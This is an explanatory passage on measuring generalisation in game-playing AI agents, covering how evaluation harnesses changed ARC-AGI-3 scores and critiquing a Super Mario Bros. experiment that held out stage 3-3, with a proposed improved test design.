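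A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. Researchers working with the ARC Prize Foundation built harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, while on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. Neither game is among the three named as targets, so the two results mainly show that a harness can help much more on some games than on others. *ARC-AGI-3* interprets them as evidence that harnesses work on games their designers have seen and not on new ones.

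GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ for another reason. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each move. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explained in July that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long conversation, so the model kept losing what it had worked out about the game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model tripled. ARC Prize responded by defending a standard setup as the fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

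ARC Prize now reports results for both setups. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, while the "Provider Adapter" uses the company's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the September model, in per cent, by how much reasoning the model was set to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
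| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The model scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest without it. The weights and the games were the same, and the adapter preserves the model's own work without adding hints about the games. So the standard score of 62.7 per cent reflects the model's trouble learning the remaining games from its visible notes alone, not an inability to learn them. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

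The choice of setup can change which model comes first. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 79 per cent to 70.3. In ARC Prize's table of results, Astra leads by 100 per cent to 97.72. The table doesn't list the setup, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so it seems to show each model's best score.

For a held-out level test, the researcher should finish the harness before anyone working on it sees the held-out levels, and describe what the harness shows the model and what it lets the model remember. The trained model, the untrained model and the random player need to use the same harness. Otherwise, an improvement that came from the harness could look like something the model learned.

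## A worked case: Super Mario Bros. with stage 3-3 held out

In 2025, Teoh and colleagues trained agents on 31 of the 32 stages of Super Mario Bros. and tested them on the remaining stage, 3-3. The agents scored close to zero there, and Teoh and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents had memorised the other stages. Stage 3-3 was a good choice to withhold, but the agents also did badly on the stages they had trained on, which leaves little reason to think that they had memorised much.

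### The published test

Teoh and colleagues published the experiment at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as part of a benchmark for agents with several goals. The Mario agent gets separate rewards for moving forward, collecting coins, and raising the game's score by stomping on enemies or breaking bricks. One user may care mostly about coins and another about speed, so the agent has to learn a range of policies that balance the three goals differently.

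Teoh and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms of this kind, GPI-LS, Envelope and PCN, and with SAC, which learned from a single reward. They ran each algorithm five times, for 3 million steps per run. After every episode, the software picked the next stage at random from the 31. The agents used Nature-CNN, the small network that almost completely failed to learn on Procgen, followed by two more layers.

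To save time, Teoh and colleagues scored the agents on only eight stages: 1-2, 3-2, 3-3, 4-3, 5-2, 5-3, 7-3 and 8-1. Of these, only 3-3 was new to the agents. To keep each run under 72 hours, they used 32 episodes for each evaluation during training, instead of the 100 they used in the benchmark's other tasks. If the eight stages shared those 32 episodes equally, each stage got four.

Stage 3-3 was held out because it shares visual features with 3-2, 4-3 and 5-3, which were all in the training set. The reasoning was that an agent that had learned to respond to what is on the screen should cope with 3-3, while one that had "merely memorized stage-specific sequences" should fail.

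### Two ways to score several goals

When an agent has several goals, its score has to summarise a whole set of policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. Nobody knows the true front for a Mario stage, but specialists trained on that stage alone can approximate it.

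Teoh and colleagues' main metric is the normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio. It first rescales each goal so that 0 is the lowest value on the specialists' front and 1 is the highest:

rescaled value = (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

With two goals, each policy becomes a point on a square, and it covers the rectangle between that point and the corner where both goals are zero. The hypervolume is the total area that an agent's policies cover, counting any overlap once. (With three goals it is a volume.) The score is then

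ratio = agent's hypervolume / specialists' hypervolume

and an agent that matches the specialists scores 1.

Suppose a stage has two goals, distance and coins, and the specialists' front consists of three policies. One covers 200 tiles and collects 4 coins, one covers 180 tiles and collects 12, and one covers 100 tiles and collects 20. After rescaling, these become the points (1, 0), (0.8, 0.5) and (0, 1). The two extreme policies add no area because each scores zero on one goal. The specialists' hypervolume is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

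The table scores three invented agents on this stage. Each has only one policy:

| Agent | Tiles | Coins | Rescaled | Hypervolume ratio | Expected utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 12 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| B | 180 | 5 | (0.8, 0.06) | 0.125 | 0.89 |
| C | 180 | 4 | (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.89 |

Agent C gets as far as the balanced specialist but has a hypervolume ratio of zero, because it collects no more coins than the specialist that collected the fewest. A near-zero result on one goal keeps the whole score low, however well the agent does on the other. A third goal makes the metric stricter, since a policy halfway up the scale on all three covers only an eighth of the cube.

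Teoh and colleagues chose evaluation stages that offer some reward for every goal, because otherwise, as on a stage without coins, every agent's hypervolume would be zero. An agent can still get a hypervolume of zero if it misses all the coins on a stage that has them.

The last column of the table shows their other metric, the expected utility ratio. To calculate it, the researcher repeatedly draws random goal weights that add up to one and finds the agent's best weighted total for each draw. The researcher then divides the average over many draws (Teoh and colleagues used 100) by the specialists' average. This metric doesn't rescale the goals, so the goal with the largest numbers dominates. In the example, that goal is distance, and agents B and C do well.

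The hypervolume ratio is reasonable for comparing algorithms meant to offer every trade-off, especially when nobody knows which trade-offs users want, but it is poor at detecting memorisation. An agent that runs and jumps competently through a new stage but ignores the coins can score zero, even though it has learned something that carries over.

### What the choice of stage gets right

Stage 3-3 looks like some of the training stages, so unfamiliar artwork is a less likely explanation for the agents' failure. Unlike a raw score, a comparison with specialists also partly accounts for how hard the stage is.

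Teoh and colleagues also checked that their benchmark satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality. They give two arguments for Mario. First, coins, enemies and bricks are visible, so the screen contains what the agent needs to choose its next action. Second, with only 32 stages and enough training, the agent can work out which stage it is in. Recognising a stage is the first step towards memorising it. Only the first argument applies to 3-3, since an agent can't recognise a stage it has never played.

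Stage 3-3 may contain obstacles the agents never met in training, even if its artwork is familiar. Before running the test, a researcher should list every type of platform and enemy in 3-3 and check that each one appears in the other 31 stages. Because 3-3 is a single stage, even a perfectly measured score there gives little evidence of how the agents would do on other new stages.

### Low scores on the trained stages

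If the agents had memorised their training stages, they should have done well on them. These are the average scores across the evaluation stages, seven of which were in the training set:

| Algorithm | Hypervolume ratio | Expected utility ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Envelope | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| PCN | 0.04 | 0.40 |

GPI-LS had the best hypervolume ratio, but its interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was only 0.07. The agents scored far below the specialists on most of the stages they had practised.

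The most useful comparison is between 3-3 and the three trained stages that resemble it, which Teoh and colleagues plot side by side. The averages in the table limit how large the gap between them can be. If all eight stages count equally and GPI-LS scored zero on 3-3, it averaged about 0.14 on the seven trained stages. Its average on the three similar stages could be higher, but no more than about 0.33, even if it scored zero on the other four. The same calculation gives at most 0.21 for Envelope and 0.11 for PCN.

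The case for memorisation is strongest if GPI-LS achieved a third of the specialists' hypervolume on the look-alikes and none on 3-3. That would be some evidence that it depended on having practised those stages. If its score on the look-alikes was closer to the average of 0.14, the drop to 3-3 would be too small to be much evidence.

GPI-LS's scores were uneven. Eight stages and five runs give 40 scores. Their mean is 0.12 but the middle half averages 0.07, so the top ten must average about 0.3. It would help to know whether those ten came mostly from the look-alikes, from easier stages or from one lucky run.

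#### The missing random floor

Teoh and colleagues report no score for a random player, and that score may be above zero. In another task from the same benchmark, the agent has to reach three goals on a grid while avoiding lava, and the best algorithm had an interquartile mean of 0.37. When Teoh and colleagues recorded one of its agents, it wandered at random across the goals instead of taking an efficient route, and they think this is probably how it scored above zero. If so, a random player might earn some points in Mario too, and the agents' low scores on the trained stages could be no better than chance.

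The floor matters even more for the expected utility ratio. Mario earns reward just by moving forward, so a player who only holds right might achieve a good part of the 0.47 score.

### Little time to memorise or to learn

Three million steps spread over 31 stages is about 97,000 steps per stage. An episode can last up to 2,000 steps, so the agent gets about 48 full-length attempts at each stage, or more if it dies early. The CoinRun agents that trained on 100 levels had 2.56 million steps per level, about 26 times as many. They finished nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones.

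An agent can do well with much less practice per level if what it learns on one level helps on others. CoinRun agents trained on 16,000 levels had only 16,000 steps on each and played new levels very well. But they trained for 256 million steps in total, about 85 times as many as the Mario agents. The Mario agents therefore had little time either to memorise individual stages or to learn the game in general.

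The algorithms that learn from stored experience could also store only 100,000 steps, compared with a million in the benchmark's other tasks. That averages about 3,200 steps for each of the 31 stages, or less than two full-length attempts. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to search thoroughly for the best settings, and kept close to ones that had worked for agents trained in a single environment.

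Teoh and colleagues also suggest that a possible weakness in some algorithms, rather than memorised layouts, could make an agent fail on 3-3, though they didn't test this in Mario. Some algorithms for problems with several goals, including GPI-LS, keep a collection of good policies and discard any that seem worse. If some stages offer much more reward than others, the collection may fill up with policies that suit those stages, while policies that suit harder ones are lost. An agent could then fail on 3-3 because it had discarded the policy it needed.

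### What the result supports

The result shows that these agents, after this much training, could not balance the three goals on 3-3 nearly as well as specialists could. It also fits Teoh and colleagues' broader conclusion that current algorithms for balancing several goals generalise poorly. Their more specific claim, that the Mario agents had memorised sequences for each stage, may be true but is not well supported.

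The two metrics also don't establish how badly the agents played. Across the evaluation stages, GPI-LS achieved about an eighth of the specialists' hypervolume but almost half (0.47) of their expected utility. The published averages don't give the expected utility for 3-3 alone. If it was also near 0.47 there, and well above what a random player would get, then the agents did transfer some of what they had learned to the new stage. They may have crossed a good part of 3-3 while missing most of the coins.

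Counting only wins can hide partial progress, as results on generated Mario levels show. The runner that Arimura and colleagues trained on 100 levels won only 9 per cent of new ones, even with ten attempts at each, but its best attempt covered 42 per cent of a new level on average. The killer and the collector, also trained on 100 levels, covered 56 and 55 per cent. We would also need to compare these figures with a random agent's before attributing them to skill. With only 31 training stages, we should expect an agent to fail often on a new one, even if it has begun to learn the game.

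The evidence of memorisation would have been stronger if the hypervolume ratio had been, say, 0.7 on 3-2, 4-3 and 5-3 but 0.05 on 3-3, with a random player near zero on all four. The agents would then clearly have mastered similar stages, and the specialists' results would show that better play was possible on 3-3. The expected utility ratio should drop similarly, because otherwise the agents might just have missed the coins. A low score on 3-3 could still come from an obstacle that the other stages lack, so the researcher would also want to test the agents on altered versions of the trained stages.

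### A better version of the test

A single reward for progress is enough to test for memorisation. The simplest test would train PPO agents with that reward and measure the share of each stage they cover and how often they finish. A researcher studying Teoh and colleagues' algorithms could keep the three rewards and report distance, coins and score separately.

The researcher can divide the 32 stages into four groups of eight and withhold each group in turn, instead of withholding just one stage. With five random seeds per group, this takes 20 training runs. Teoh and colleagues' Mario experiment also used 20, five for each of four algorithms. Withholding every stage individually, with five seeds each, would take 160 runs.

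Each agent trains on 24 stages. Every stage then has scores from 15 agents that trained on it and five that didn't. The generalisation gap for a stage is the difference between the average scores of these two groups.

#### Dividing the stages

The four stages that look alike (3-2, 3-3, 4-3 and 5-3) should go into four different groups, so that whenever one is held out, the other three are in the training set, as in the original test.

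Stages with nearly the same layout should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Super Mario Bros. reuses several layouts with more obstacles. For example, 5-3 is a harder version of 1-3, and 7-3 is a harder version of 2-3. An agent trained on 1-3 and tested on 5-3 could do well by remembering the layout.

The underwater stages 2-2 and 7-2 also share a layout, but keeping them together leaves the agents tested on them with hardly any swimming practice. Scores on these stages should therefore be reported separately.

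#### Training and testing

Training for 60 million steps would give each agent 2.5 million steps per stage, about as many as the CoinRun agents had per level when they trained on 100 levels. The researcher should also decide in advance how well the agents must do on their training stages, such as covering 70 per cent of the average stage. If they fall short, the test can't show whether they memorised anything.

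Only the final version of each agent needs a full evaluation. If each of the 20 agents played 20 episodes on each of the 32 stages, the total would be 12,800 episodes.

Every stage is held out in turn, so the choice of stages adds uncertainty only to claims about new stages of the same kind. If the gap has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across stages, a test on one stage has a standard error of 25 points from that variation alone. With 32 independent stages, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, but the real figure would be somewhat higher because some of the stages are so similar.

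A random player and a script that holds the right button should play all 32 stages under the same rules. Training a specialist agent for each stage would add 32 runs to the original 20. It would take less compute to record an existing agent's score on a stage held out from its training, then train it further on that stage.

#### Edited copies of trained stages

The researcher can also make two edited copies of each of the eight stages that Teoh and colleagues used for evaluation, which gives 16 extra levels. The copies have the same artwork, enemies and types of obstacle, but the pits and enemies are a few tiles from their original positions. An agent that reacts to what it sees should adjust, while one that has memorised the stage should start to fail at the first change.

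An edited copy might also be harder than the original. The five agents that never trained on the stage provide a check, because to them the original and the copy are equally new. Suppose the results for one stage, as the average share covered, are:

| Agents | Original | Edited copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 that trained on the stage | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| 5 that did not | 22% | 20% | 2 points |

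The agents that hadn't trained on the stage did about equally well on both versions, so the edits made the stage only slightly harder. The remaining 48 points of the drop come from training on the original, and a drop of that size would be good evidence of memorisation. If the trained agents had instead covered 76 per cent of the edited copies, they would mostly have been reacting to the screen, and a low score on another stage would need a different explanation.
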